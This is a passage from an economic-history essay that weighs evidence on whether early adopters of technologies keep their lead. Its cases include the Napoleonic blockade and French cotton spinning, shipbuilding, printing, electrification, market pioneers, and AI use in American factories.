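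In the 2015 version of the paper, Juhász measures the detour from records of ship movements. She counts a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, because sea transport was cheaper. On this measure, the average distance from London to a French department, or administrative district, rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Leaving out the error term, her equation for the effect on spinning is:

S = α + δ + γ ln(D)

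S is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand inhabitants and D is the effective distance from London. α covers a department's unchanging characteristics, and δ covers changes that affected the whole empire. Juhász estimates γ, the coefficient on ln D, at about 33, so doubling the distance added about 23 spindles per thousand people (33 × ln 2). The empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. The two largest spinning departments had been near Lyon, but by 1812 the two largest were on the Channel coast.

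Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Wool spinning and leather tanning did not move north, as they should have if the war had simply favoured northern industry. The price of raw cotton rose everywhere, so the increase gave neither region an advantage. The government did not favour cotton either. Napoleon disliked the industry's dependence on imports and offered a prize of a million francs for a machine to spin flax instead.

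Among departments at the same distance from London, the blockade helped spinning grow more where more men could sign their names and where universities were closer. This suggests that earlier preparation helped places use the opportunity. Juhász warns that temporary protection may achieve little where such conditions are missing.

### How long the French lead lasted

In 1922 the economic historian Eli Heckscher dismissed the wartime growth of French cotton as a "hothouse" development that depended on artificial protection. Juhász tests this by asking what became of the spindles that departments had gained because of the blockade:

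| Year | Spindles resulting from each extra spindle in 1812 | Total spindles in France |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1 | About 1 million |
| 1840 | 2–3 | 3 million |
| 1887 | 5–6 | Almost 5 million |

The absolute gap, in the first section's sense, grew by about 2.3 per cent a year between 1812 and 1887, while the whole industry grew by about 2.1 per cent. The protected departments' lead in spindles therefore kept growing, but their share of the national total stayed roughly constant. Many southern departments lost spindles outright, which would not have happened if they had only been slow to receive British technology.

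Old equipment cannot explain this persistence, because a spinning jenny wore out in about ten years and was fairly cheap to replace. Juhász thinks spinners learned from experience and from one another. In departments where the blockade had created more spinning by 1812, firms produced more per worker in 1840.

The benefit to the wider economy faded. Departments with more spinning in 1812 had higher industrial output per head in 1860, 1896, 1930 and 2000. When Juhász counts only the spinning that the blockade caused, the advantage is clear in 1860 but no longer distinguishable from zero in 1896. The simple correlation probably reflects whatever had attracted industry to those departments in the first place, so a historian relying on it could easily have credited early adoption with a lead of nearly two hundred years.

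The long-run estimates are imprecise, because the blockade predicts where spinning was located in 1812 less strongly than statisticians usually require of an instrument. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so its industry never faced completely free competition at home. But it did compete abroad, and cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of French exports by 1828.

A region with more machines did not necessarily have better ones. The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* that a "mechanised" spindle could be on a machine that a worker cranked by hand. Normandy's spinning industry grew a great deal during the blockade, but decades later the region had few modern factories, and most of its firms still used semi-automatic machines that needed much manual labour.

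Juhász is also cautious about applying her results today. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), she said the case for temporary protection applies only to countries that are behind the leaders. Companies can now move technology and staff abroad much more easily than they could in 1806, so a country that is behind may not need years of protection to learn.

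### Shipbuilders and the change from wood to metal

An early lead can be lost when the technology changes. In the mid-nineteenth century, North America led the world in building wooden ships and had the longer experience, but metal ships needed different materials and skills. Hanlon (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding*, finds that the industry moved to Britain, where metal was cheaper.

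Britain's price advantage largely disappeared after 1890, but it continued to lead the world in shipbuilding. In 1913 British shipyards built 58 per cent of the world's ships, compared with just over 8 per cent for the United States. Hanlon attributes this lead to Britain's pools of skilled workers. A new yard in a British shipbuilding town could hire people who had already built metal ships, while an American yard on the Atlantic coast often had to train its own workers. The American yard also had to sell its first, expensive ships in competition with experienced British builders.

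Hanlon (2017), in *Dynamic Comparative Advantage in International Shipbuilding*, compares the Atlantic coast, where American shipbuilders faced British competition, with the sheltered market of the Great Lakes, to separate the effect of competition from other American problems. The Atlantic builders struggled to switch to metal. This suggests that Americans could learn the new methods, but not easily while competing with a more experienced rival. The comparison is imperfect because the Great Lakes were also close to iron ore and had a growing demand for ships to carry it.

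The United States later tried to catch up through a crash programme. After it entered the First World War in 1917, the government paid for enormous new shipyards, including one at Hog Island in Pennsylvania that employed 41,000 people at its peak. Noahpinion's *Why Can't the U.S. Build Ships?* describes how these yards assembled standard ships from parts made all over the country. Between June and December 1918, four government yards built as much tonnage as the whole world had built in an average year before the war. However, the ships cost nearly three times as much as similar British ones. Missing skills do not explain the whole difference, because wartime prices and haste must account for some of it.

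Britain's early experience with metal ships kept it ahead for at least two decades after the original reason for its lead had disappeared. North America had early experience with wooden ships, but this gave it little protection.

### Early electricity in Switzerland

Skills also seem to explain the lasting effects of early electricity in Switzerland, where its commercial use began in 1879. At first, electricity could not travel far, so places with suitable rivers could adopt it before others. Transmission then improved rapidly, so places without waterpower could buy electricity from elsewhere. Brey uses this sequence in *Sparking Knowledge* to study what happened after local waterpower had lost most of its advantage.

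Brey finds that early adoption helped local economies in both the short and the long run. He attributes the lasting effect to people in the early places acquiring more education and skills and coming up with more innovations. He finds no evidence that the effect lasted because these places went on using more electricity, attracted more people, accumulated more machinery or received a windfall from their rivers.

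If Brey is right, early adoption also served as preparation for later technologies. Other districts could catch up by connecting to the grid, but a connection could not give them an experienced and inventive workforce. His result fits absorptive capacity, the idea that what people already know helps them learn related things.

The natural experiment is less clean than the blockade in one respect. Swiss rivers had driven textile mills long before 1879, so some of the places suited to electricity may already have had more industry and more skilled workers. Brey therefore has to separate the effect of the potential to generate electricity from the effect of older uses of water. In *Technology Adoption and Women's Rights*, Brey, Cefala and Garcia-Peñalosa use the same differences in waterpower to argue that early electricity also had effects well beyond industry, increasing support for women's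 right to vote by making districts more prosperous.

Workers did not need much education to benefit from electricity in the short run. In early twentieth-century Sweden, parishes near hydroelectric power stations were more likely to adopt electricity, and *Power for progress* (2025) reports that earnings rose in the parishes that did. The gains were largest among poorer workers and those with only primary schooling. This is consistent with Brey's results, because the people who gain most when a technology arrives need not be the ones whose skills keep a region ahead decades later.

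### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing is a much older case. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in Mainz in about 1450, and by 1500 some 200 of more than 1,000 European cities had presses, according to Dittmar's *Information technology and economic change* (VoxEU, 2011). Dittmar finds that the cities with presses grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them.

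This effect is small when measured per year. Suppose that two cities each had 10,000 people in 1500, and that the one without a press grew by 30 per cent over the century, to 13,000. The one with a press would have grown by 48 per cent, to 14,800. That 14 per cent gap is equivalent to an extra 0.13 per cent of growth a year, which nobody at the time would have noticed from one year to the next.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar finds that the cities they chose had not been growing faster beforehand, and he also uses distance from Mainz as an instrument for early adoption. The technique spread with the printers who had learned it, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press early. The instrument is valid only if being near Mainz affected growth in the sixteenth century solely through early presses. This is open to question, partly because the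 Reformation began in the same part of Europe and was stronger in cities with presses.

Dittmar notes that economists had found no sign of printing's effect in national statistics, possibly because people moved to the printing cities from elsewhere. If an extra 1,800 people moved to one city from its neighbours, the city would have gained from its press without any change in the country's population. The French results have a similar limitation. Part of the growth of spinning in the north coincided with its decline in the south, so comparing the two regions cannot show how much France gained as a whole.

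### American research during the Second World War

In 1941 the United States set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development to direct civilian scientists towards wartime needs. It paid for work on radar, medicine and many other subjects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) use data on all the inventions the Office funded to compare places and technological fields that received more support with those that received less.

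Gross and Sampat find that the funding created local clusters of inventors working on the same technologies, and raised employment and the number of new companies in high-technology industries. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, about twenty-five years after the funding ended. They attribute this mainly to agglomeration, the advantage that people and companies gain from being near others in the same field. For example, an electronics company would find more engineers to hire in a city that already had several such companies.

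The funding also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies that the government had chosen for the war. This shift is closer to lock-in than the growth of the clusters is. It wasn't necessarily harmful, since radar research was useful in peacetime too, but the government chose those technologies without considering what the country would need decades later.

The office gave much of its money to universities and companies that already had excellent scientists, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the centre of American radar research. Some of these places would probably have pulled ahead without the war. Comparing the same clusters before and after 1941 removes any advantage that stayed constant, but not one that was already about to grow. The case also shows that a crash programme can leave a lasting advantage, but this one took place in a country with thousands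 of trained scientists, many of whom had spent decades preparing for other work.

### Early farmers who fell behind

Over a much longer period, a head start may turn into a disadvantage. People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East began farming thousands of years before people in Scandinavia, and their societies were among the first with cities and writing. *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic?* (Olsson and Paik, 2020) finds that the parts of Europe, North Africa and western Asia that began farming earlier are now poorer on average.

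Olsson and Paik used carbon dates from many archaeological sites to estimate when farming began, and compared these estimates with modern incomes across about 60 countries, 280 medium-sized regions and 1,400 small ones. In all three samples, places that began farming earlier tended to have lower incomes. *A Western Reversal since the Neolithic?*, an earlier version of their paper, suggests that early farming encouraged autocratic government. The section on early rules discusses political explanations of this kind.

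Their result is the clearest example here of followers overtaking leaders, but it is weaker evidence that early farming caused the reversal. Farming spread from the south-east to the north-west, so its starting date is also a rough measure of distance from the Fertile Crescent. Rainfall, coal and access to the Atlantic all vary in roughly the same direction, and any of them could have helped north-western Europe later. There was no blockade or other accident that would allow researchers to separate the effects of these factors from those of farming.

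The reversal also took thousands of years, so it has little bearing on a government with a thirty-year forecast. But it is evidence against the idea that an early advantage must keep producing others.

### Using a technology widely

Regions within one country usually have the same laws, currency and schools. Countries differ more from each other, and the date of adoption seems to have become less important between them. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measure two gaps between rich and poor countries. The first is in the adoption lag, which is how long a country takes to start using a technology after its invention. The second is in the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived.

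In a 2014 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri say the data cover twenty-five major technologies over two centuries. Adoption lags have converged, meaning poor countries now receive new technologies much sooner after rich ones than they used to. But the difference in intensity of use has grown. For example, a poor country might once have adopted a machine fifty years after a rich one and then used half as many per person. If it now adopts a new machine after only ten years but uses a quarter as many per person, it has fallen further behind in use despite adopting sooner.

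Comin and Mestieri find that adoption lags explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used technologies explain the growing gap in the twentieth. In the 2013 version of their paper, the two together account for 80 per cent of the divergence in incomes since 1820. These figures depend on a model of how technology affects growth. Higher incomes may also lead to more intensive use, because people in rich countries can afford more telephones and cars. The finding that adoption lags shrank does not depend on the model in the same way, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that being first gives a country a permanent lead.

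The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about powerful countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the greatest long-term gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry, whereas many accounts of economic power focus on which country dominates the newest industries. In his view, how widely a country uses these technologies matters most, and that depends on whether it can train large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding scientists.

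Ding's main example is the period before the First World War. Germany led in the chemical industry and in much of the science behind it, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that it did so by spreading machine tools and mass-production methods through many industries, helped by a broad system of engineering education. He makes a similar case about Japan, which led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where businesses used computers more widely. He expects that in artificial intelligence, too, wide use will matter more than early breakthroughs.

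The United States might have overtaken Britain and Germany without better engineering schools, because it also had a much larger population, abundant natural resources and a huge domestic market. This is a serious difficulty for the argument. Juhász could separate the effect of the blockade from that of a department's other advantages, but Ding studies three industrial revolutions with a few countries in each, so he cannot separate the effect of the schools from these other causes. The Swiss evidence also weakens the contrast between early and wide use, because adopting electricity early seems to have led districts to develop a more skilled workforce.

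Shipbuilding fits Ding's argument. Britain led the industry until the First World War, but by then the American economy was already larger than Britain's. Early skill can therefore secure a country's position in one industry for decades without securing its overall position. This gives the government with the thirty-year forecast a reason to train engineers who can apply the technology in many industries, instead of spending everything on being first to build it.

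### When a map produces false evidence

The economist Morgan Kelly has raised a more basic doubt about persistence studies, which connect events in the distant past with differences between places today. In *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides, he looks at 25 of them, most from leading journals. Fourteen report a t statistic (the size of an estimate divided by its standard error, or margin of uncertainty) above 3.3. Chance alone should produce one that large only about once in a thousand attempts. Six of the studies report values above 5.1. Kelly suspects that these results are too good to be true.

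Neighbouring places resemble each other, which can make statistical results look stronger than they are. If a researcher has data on 90 districts, but they form ten regions of nine districts that always rise and fall together, she effectively has ten observations. Her true standard error is then three times as large as a calculation based on 90 independent districts would suggest, so a t statistic reported as 4.5 should be 1.5. Chance would produce a value of 4.5 less than once in 100,000 attempts, but a value of 1.5 in roughly 15 per cent of them. Two variables that both change gradually from north to south will also appear to be related, even if neither affects the other.

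Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 persistence studies, which use a historical variable to explain a modern outcome. He tested them with spatial noise, which consists of random numbers generated so that nearby places have similar values, as they do on a rainfall map. When Kelly replaced the historical variable with noise, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the original variable had. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable often still appeared to explain it, although no real connection could exist.

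Kelly found that a standard measure called the Moran statistic could predict which results were at risk. It shows whether a statistical model's errors are similar in neighbouring places. If the model underestimates income in one district and in all the districts around it, it has probably missed something those districts have in common. Kelly recommends caution about any study that does not report both this statistic and a comparison with noise.

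Researchers can reply to this criticism that a result that looks no better than noise may still be true, because the test shows only that the evidence is too weak to tell. Many historical influences did spread gradually from place to place, so a method that discounts every gradual pattern may also discount real effects. Some studies also supplement the map by comparing places on either side of a border, following the same places before and after an event, or checking outcomes that the event should not have affected.

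Later work turned the criticism into methods other researchers can use. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (2021), Kelly proposes judging a historical variable by whether it outperforms artificial noise with the same spatial pattern. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024; published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025), Conley and Kelly add a new regression procedure and two tests, one that replaces the supposed cause with noise and one that uses artificial outcomes. In *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025), DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues propose using data on other outcomes in the same places. For example, if two distant cities tend to have similar wages, rents and unemployment, a researcher should not treat them as independent just because they are far apart.

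Judging by their designs, some studies in this section are more open to the criticism than others. Olsson and Paik's is the most vulnerable because the starting date of farming and modern income both change gradually across the same area, so their 1,400 small regions provide far fewer than 1,400 independent pieces of evidence. Dittmar's use of distance from Mainz is also vulnerable, because distance from any single point changes smoothly from place to place. His finding that the printing cities had not been growing faster before they adopted printing partly protects his result from this problem.

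The French blockade had its strongest effect in the north-west and its weakest in the south-east, a gradual pattern of the kind that worries Kelly. In the 2015 version, Juhász allows for similarities only between departments within half a degree of each other, or about 55 kilometres. A typical French department is nearly 80 kilometres across, so this correction covers few pairs of neighbours. Her other checks are more reassuring. She compares each department with itself before the blockade, and the short-run result hardly changes when she allows the northern half of the empire to follow its own trend. The long-run results are less protected against this problem because they come from comparing different departments decades later.

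Brey's study is at more risk if the potential for waterpower mainly separates the mountains from the plains than if it varies sharply between neighbouring valleys. Gross and Sampat compare fields of technology as well as places, so a general trend in one part of the country is less likely to mislead them. The finding that adoption lags have shrunk describes a change over time and doesn't depend on this kind of test. Hanlon's comparison has a different weakness because it relies heavily on the contrast between the Atlantic coast and the Great Lakes, and a better standard error cannot rule out some other difference between the two.

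## Firms that entered early, prepared early or followed

A region can keep an early lead even when its first firms fail, because other owners hire the same skilled workers. Studies of regions therefore don't show whether a company gains by entering a market before its rivals. Marketing researchers began studying this question in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s most of their evidence suggested that pioneers gained a large and lasting advantage.

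### Pioneers that the surveys missed

Much of that evidence came from PIMS, a database built from surveys of businesses. Firms that called themselves pioneers held an average of 29 per cent of their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found several faults in this figure. The surveys covered only surviving firms, so a pioneer that had gone bankrupt did not lower the average. Each business's answers came from one person, who might know little about events decades earlier. The question allowed a firm to call itself "one of the pioneers", and 52 per cent did, including firms that competed directly with each other.

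Golder and Tellis instead used historical records to look for the first firm to sell each of 36 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders. Where they could, they used articles and books from the period. Old sources help because reputations change. In 1965 a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description that a reader today might associate with McDonald's.

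Their results differ greatly from those of the surveys. The last column below covers what Golder and Tellis call early leaders, the firms with the largest share while sales of the product were first growing quickly:

| | Self-described pioneers in earlier surveys | First firms to sell the product | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
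| Still led the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Failed firms count as zero in the pioneers' average market share. Excluding them raises the average from 10 to 19 per cent, which accounts for about half of the difference from the surveys. Golder and Tellis suspect that much of the rest comes from mistaking early leaders for pioneers, because the early leaders' share of 28 per cent is so close to the surveys' figure. For example, researchers had named Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale fourteen years earlier. Sony's Betamax recorder came twelve years after Ampex began selling video recorders.

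Most pioneers lost their lead quickly. Among the 16 products that appeared after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led its market for five years. About 67 per cent of pioneers of durable goods failed, compared with 28 per cent of pioneers of goods such as food and soap. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

A lead that a firm gained later could last much longer. The magazine *Advertising Age* found that the leading brands of 1923 were still first in 1983 in 19 of 25 American markets, though its list may favour stable markets. Golder and Tellis traced the origins of twelve of these markets and found only one, vegetable shortening, where the lasting leader had been the first to sell the product.

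### Whether followers do better

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers. The delay was 19 years for products that appeared before the Second World War and five years for later ones. Golder and Tellis suggest that a company might benefit from letting others explore a market and then entering with enough money to lead it.

The figures support this advice less strongly than they appear to. The early leaders include only the followers that succeeded, so a company that chooses to enter late cannot count on becoming one. Suppose a pioneer has an 11 per cent chance of leading its market in the long run, and ten followers share the remaining 89 per cent equally. Each follower then has an 8.9 per cent chance, lower than the pioneer's. With five followers, each would have a chance of nearly 18 per cent. A follower's chance about equals the pioneer's when there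 are eight followers, and some markets had far more. Xerox, for example, entered copying when about thirty firms were already making copiers.

The failure rate of 47 per cent has a similar limitation, because Golder and Tellis did not work out how often ordinary followers failed. They do cite Glazer's study of Iowa newspapers between 1836 and 1976, which made this comparison. In towns where newspapers succeeded, the first one survived longer than the second, but across all towns first and second newspapers survived equally long.

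Some of the failures may also have made money for their owners. Golder and Tellis count a firm as a failure when it stops selling the product under its original brand name, and the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported the objection that many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit. A pioneer can also earn good money during a few years without competitors. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that they measured market share rather than profit.

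The result also depends on how broadly a researcher defines a market. Xerox was a follower in copying, because 3M had sold a copier nine years earlier, but it would be a pioneer if plain-paper copying were a separate market. Golder and Tellis reply that if every small subdivision counts as a market, any leader can claim to have pioneered one.

Followers that overtake the pioneer usually offer something different. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes two ways to do this. A follower may see more clearly what buyers want, as Nestlé did when its Taster's Choice overtook Maxim, the first freeze-dried coffee. It may also keep improving the product, as Gillette did after the Star company had sold safety razors for 27 years. In both cases the follower could learn from the pioneer's product before committing to its own.

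### Radio makers and television

The history of American television makes it easier to separate being prepared from being first. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, collected data on the experience of all American radio manufacturers and the survival of every firm that entered the television industry, including the failures that the marketing surveys left out. Firms with more experience in radio were more likely to start making televisions, survived longer and held larger market shares. Former radio makers came to dominate the industry.

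A firm's years in radio measure its preparation because they came before it sold any televisions. Radio makers already knew how to design circuits, run assembly lines and sell electrical goods to households, and they could use those skills whichever design of television succeeded. Their advantage also fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, which is that firms are better at recognizing and using new knowledge when they already know something related.

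RCA had both kinds of head start. It was the first company to sell colour televisions, in 1954, and it is one of only four pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample that still led their markets. But RCA had been in the radio business for decades by then, so being first does not fully explain its lead. The business led in sales, but General Electric later sold it to the French company Thomson because it was not profitable enough.

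Radio experience may not explain the whole difference in how television makers fared. A firm that had survived twenty years in radio probably had capable managers and cash, which would have helped it in any new industry. Because firms did not get radio experience at random, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of what a firm had learned from the effect of being well run and well funded.

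The radio makers learned while earning money from radios, so preparing for television cost them little, and they could wait until television was close before deciding whether to enter. A government that trains engineers for a technology nobody can yet use has to pay the full cost and guess which skills will carry over. Like the radio makers, the American builders of wooden ships had decades of experience, but little of it helped them build in metal.

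### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Even a firm with the right skills may gain little from a new technology until it has changed the rest of its business. Paul David, who also studied QWERTY, made this argument about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He wanted to explain why productivity was growing slowly at the time even though companies were buying computers. He thought that factories had gone through something similar when they adopted electric power.

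New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network's summary of David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine at the same speed through long shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine.

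Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how this system gave way to electric motors between 1880 and 1930. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they used smaller motors to drive groups of machines, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Only then could they remove the shafts, put up lighter buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. These changes, more than the saving in energy, allowed a factory to produce more with the same labour and equipment.

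An owner with a sound old building had good reason to delay. Suppose a redesigned factory would save $10,000 a year but require a new building costing $200,000. At 6 per cent, the interest alone would be $12,000 a year, so he would do better to keep the old one. A competitor whose building has worn out must pay for a new one anyway, so choosing the electric design saves him the full $10,000 a year. An owner who bought a motor in 1890 could therefore fall behind one who built a new factory in 1920.

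The speed of adoption fits this explanation. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920, according to a retelling of David's paper. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports that they supplied 80 per cent by 1930. Faster productivity growth also came late. Total factor productivity compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for over a quarter of a century and then by about 6 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

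David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this acceleration with the new kind of factory. But the timing does not prove that electricity caused it, because American management methods and labour markets were changing in the same years. Data on individual factories would help, but the original returns of the American manufacturing census no longer exist, so economists have had to rely mainly on industry totals. *Gains from factory electrification* instead uses state reports to follow individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. David (1989) also warned that the comparison with computers has many limitations if readers take it too literally.

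The old factories locked firms in only weakly, and the lock-in ended as the buildings wore out. While it lasted, a firm got a head start from being free to redesign its factory around motors, and little from buying the motors early.

### Experience that narrowed one agency's view

Old assumptions can hold a firm back, just as old buildings can. The organisational researcher Virginia Leavell spent three years studying two public water agencies on the West Coast of the United States that were planning to buy smart meters, which can report a customer's water use every 15 minutes. Her paper, *Anticipating the Digital*, covers the period before either agency bought the meters, when staff were still deciding what to use them for.

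One agency, which Leavell calls Fogtown, had used an earlier generation of digital meters for two decades. The other, Suntown, still relied mostly on mechanical ones. Despite their experience with digital meters, Fogtown's staff treated smart meters as replacement hardware for a failing system. Suntown's staff planned to use the data to find leaks, manage peak demand and change how the agency worked.

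Leavell attributes the difference to "interpretive debt", her term for the way past decisions about a technology's purpose can fix people's view of it, so that they overlook new uses. Suntown's staff knew they lacked experience and consulted outside experts and other agencies about every part of the system. Fogtown's staff sought less advice, and mainly wanted support for an upgrade they had already decided they needed.

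Details in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why organisations should prepare for digital innovation early* (2026) suggest other explanations too. Repairs to the old equipment constantly interrupted Fogtown's meter readers, so the agency urgently needed to replace it. It had also seen a desalination project fail, and its managers felt that the city council had not protected them from public complaints. They might have avoided another ambitious project regardless of which meters they had used before.

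Leavell studied only two agencies, so she cannot tell how much each of these causes mattered. Her study also does not show which agency made the better choice, because it ends before the meters were in use. Suntown's plans might prove too ambitious, and Fogtown might get a reliable system at a lower price. Her evidence does show that experience with an earlier version is not the same as preparation for the next one. Fogtown had adopted early and was still paying to maintain its earlier system, while Suntown prepared by studying the new system before committing to any part of it.

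### Early AI in American factories

The best recent evidence on firms that adopted artificial intelligence early comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records covering tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. This was before chatbots such as ChatGPT became widespread. The factories' AI made predictions or recommendations from data, such as a camera system that learns to spot defective products.

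McElheran and colleagues find a J-curve, in which performance falls before it rises. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity at first. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play." Factories that used AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all of which suggests that they were reorganising production.

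The early users that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use was associated with 0.8 per cent growth in employment over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 per cent.

Older factories suffered most of the early losses. About half of their losses came from giving up management practices that had worked well, such as "lean" methods, which keep stocks low and let workers deal with problems as they arise. Some of what a factory does is also hard to change. McElheran and colleagues note that owners largely decide when they set up a factory whether it will make goods to order or for stock. A factory that produces for stock depends on forecasts, so it may have more use for a technology that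 makes predictions.

### Separating selection from effect

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so a difference between users and non-users may reflect the kind of firm that adopts. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that 22.8 per cent of factories reported using any AI in 2021. These factories tended to be larger, to have more structured management, and to use cloud computing and predictive software. Having older computer systems on site did not predict adoption. As with Fogtown's meters, long experience with an earlier technology was not necessarily good preparation.

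Productivity before adoption did not predict which factories would use AI. This makes it less likely that the early losses arose because weaker factories adopted it. Selection could still explain some of the later growth, since a firm that already plans to expand has more reason to buy new technology and would have grown anyway.

To deal with selection, McElheran and colleagues use an instrument based on whether a shortage of AI skills held a factory back from adopting AI. This gives a much larger early loss, of roughly 44 per cent. They stress that the figure applies only to factories whose decision depended on those skills, not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted anyway. A similar calculation suggests that labour productivity was 40 per cent higher in factories that did not use AI themselves but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere, so part of the benefit may have appeared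 in different factories from the loss. Both figures are so large that they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. They would also be wrong if factories with AI skills differed from the rest in ways the data do not record.

An earlier version of the paper claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve. The December 2025 version, still marked preliminary, describes the findings only as consistent with a J-curve.

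Like the old surveys of pioneers, the figures for later gains cover only survivors. Suppose that 100 factories adopt AI, 100 similar ones do not, and each produces 100 units. If ten adopters close and the other 90 grow by 8 per cent, the adopters' total output falls to 9,720. If five non-adopters close and the other 95 grow by 4 per cent, their total falls to 9,880. The surviving adopters have grown twice as fast as the surviving non-adopters, but the adopters as a group produce less. A manager deciding whether to adopt therefore needs to know how many early users closed.

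### When later adopters catch up

A J-curve can also make an early lead appear to compound when it is only temporary. Suppose that AI lowers a factory's productivity by 4 per cent at first, makes no difference after two years and raises it by 4 per cent from the fourth year onwards. One factory adopts in 2017 and another in 2021:

| Year | Effect on the early adopter | Effect on the later adopter | Early adopter's lead, in percentage points |
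|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −4% | None yet | −4 |
| 2019 | 0% | None yet | 0 |
| 2021 | +4% | −4% | 8 |
| 2023 | +4% | 0% | 4 |
| 2025 | +4% | +4% | 0 |

The early adopter fell behind, recovered and was 8 points ahead by 2021, but its advantage had disappeared by 2025. A researcher whose data stopped in 2021 might reasonably conclude that the advantage was growing.

McElheran and colleagues have performance data only up to 2022 and do not know the exact year in which each factory adopted AI, so they cannot say when the gains begin to exceed the losses or what happens in the long run. Their results are consistent with an early lead that keeps growing, but also with one that vanishes once later adopters have reorganised their factories. Later adopters might even recover sooner if they can hire people who learned from the early adopters' mistakes. To show that the advantage compounds, a researcher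 would have to find that early adopters were still increasing their lead after later adopters had recovered from their own losses.

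## Rules and institutions created before a technology matured

Rules written before a technology matures may be harder to reverse than early purchases. A company that chose the wrong technology can replace it as soon as its owners are willing to pay, but a law binds every company in the country, and changing it usually takes a majority in parliament. Several governments and groups of scientists have written rules early enough to test this.

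### Why institutions persist

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics is unusually prone to increasing returns. He begins with four causes that Arthur had identified in technologies. A new regulator has set-up costs, such as hiring inspectors and writing procedures, which any replacement would have to pay again. Its staff and the companies they inspect learn to work with its rules. Companies also gain from coordination, because a product that meets the same rules as everyone else's is easier to sell. Finally, people who expect the rules to last make plans that depend on them, so they have a reason to defend the rules later.

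Pierson adds political power, which Arthur's model lacks. People with authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may grow until hardly anyone challenges it. This might explain Olsson and Paik's finding that regions where farming began early are now poorer. If early harvests supported autocratic rulers, those rulers could have made laws that protected their position and discouraged trade or invention. But this explanation has to cover thousands of years, during which these regions changed their rulers and laws many times.

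Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can move a market away from a worse one by paying people to switch. Pierson replies that a better institution has no such owner, because nobody can patent it. Politicians also have less reason than investors to care about distant benefits. Suppose that replacing a bad law would cost $10 million this year and save $2 million a year after that. Over 20 years the country would gain $30 million, but a politician who counts only the two years before the next election sees a loss of $6 million. Some laws are also designed to be hard to change. Legislators may want to bind the opponents who will later replace them, and a king may give parliament control of taxation so that his subjects will trust him not to seize their wealth.

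Governments can sometimes force a change that individuals could not organise. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together. He considers it a modest case because switching cost fairly little, but even so, Britain's road signs still use miles.

Pierson's evidence on how long institutions last is more mixed than his theory suggests. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had each, at some time, enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. By the late 1990s, 26 were still that large. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, but only 10 were still above it. Pierson points out that those that had fallen below it may still have had many members.

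### How institutions change gradually

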